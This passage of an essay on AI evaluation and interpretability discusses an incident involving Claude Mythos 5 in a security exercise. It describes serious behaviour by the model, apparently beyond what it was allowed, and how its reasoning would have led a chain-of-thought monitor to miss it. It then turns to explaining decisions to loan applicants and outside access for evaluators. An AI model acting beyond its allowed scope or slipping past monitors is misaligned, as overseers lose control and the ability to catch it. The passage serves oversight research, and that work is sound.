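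Anthropic's pre-release checks also did not reveal behaviour as serious as that of Claude Mythos 5. Its testers had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. A new monitor that reads the chain of thought would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat it as if nothing real was at stake. These failures support Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about rare cases, which applies to tests of behaviour as much as to maps.

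There are proofs that hold for every input in a region for small image classifiers, but nothing comparable for an agent with access to the internet. Developers can still use partial maps to reduce risk, as long as other safeguards don't depend on them. Anthropic found that its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. It also believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

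### Giving reasons to the person affected

Someone who is refused a loan wants to know what in their application made the difference and whether the lender was entitled to use it. Editing the application and rerunning the model can help them, whereas a trace through millions of neurons would not. This is possible even when the lender has never seen the model's weights.

The explanation has to be true of that person's case, use terms they can check or dispute, and include every factor that would have changed the decision. An incomplete list of concepts can omit such a factor. The model's own account is not a safe substitute. Anthropic drew this lesson from its July report, and now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

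Outsiders are at a disadvantage in disputes about a closed model's internal steps because they cannot overwrite its activations or apply the Jacobian lens to it. They have to study open models instead or ask the developer for access. METR, an independent evaluator, has an initial eight-week agreement to investigate the Claude incidents, which lets it see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees. Anthropic has also published the Claude Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can propose another explanation, but only someone who can run that model can test the explanation on an edited transcript.
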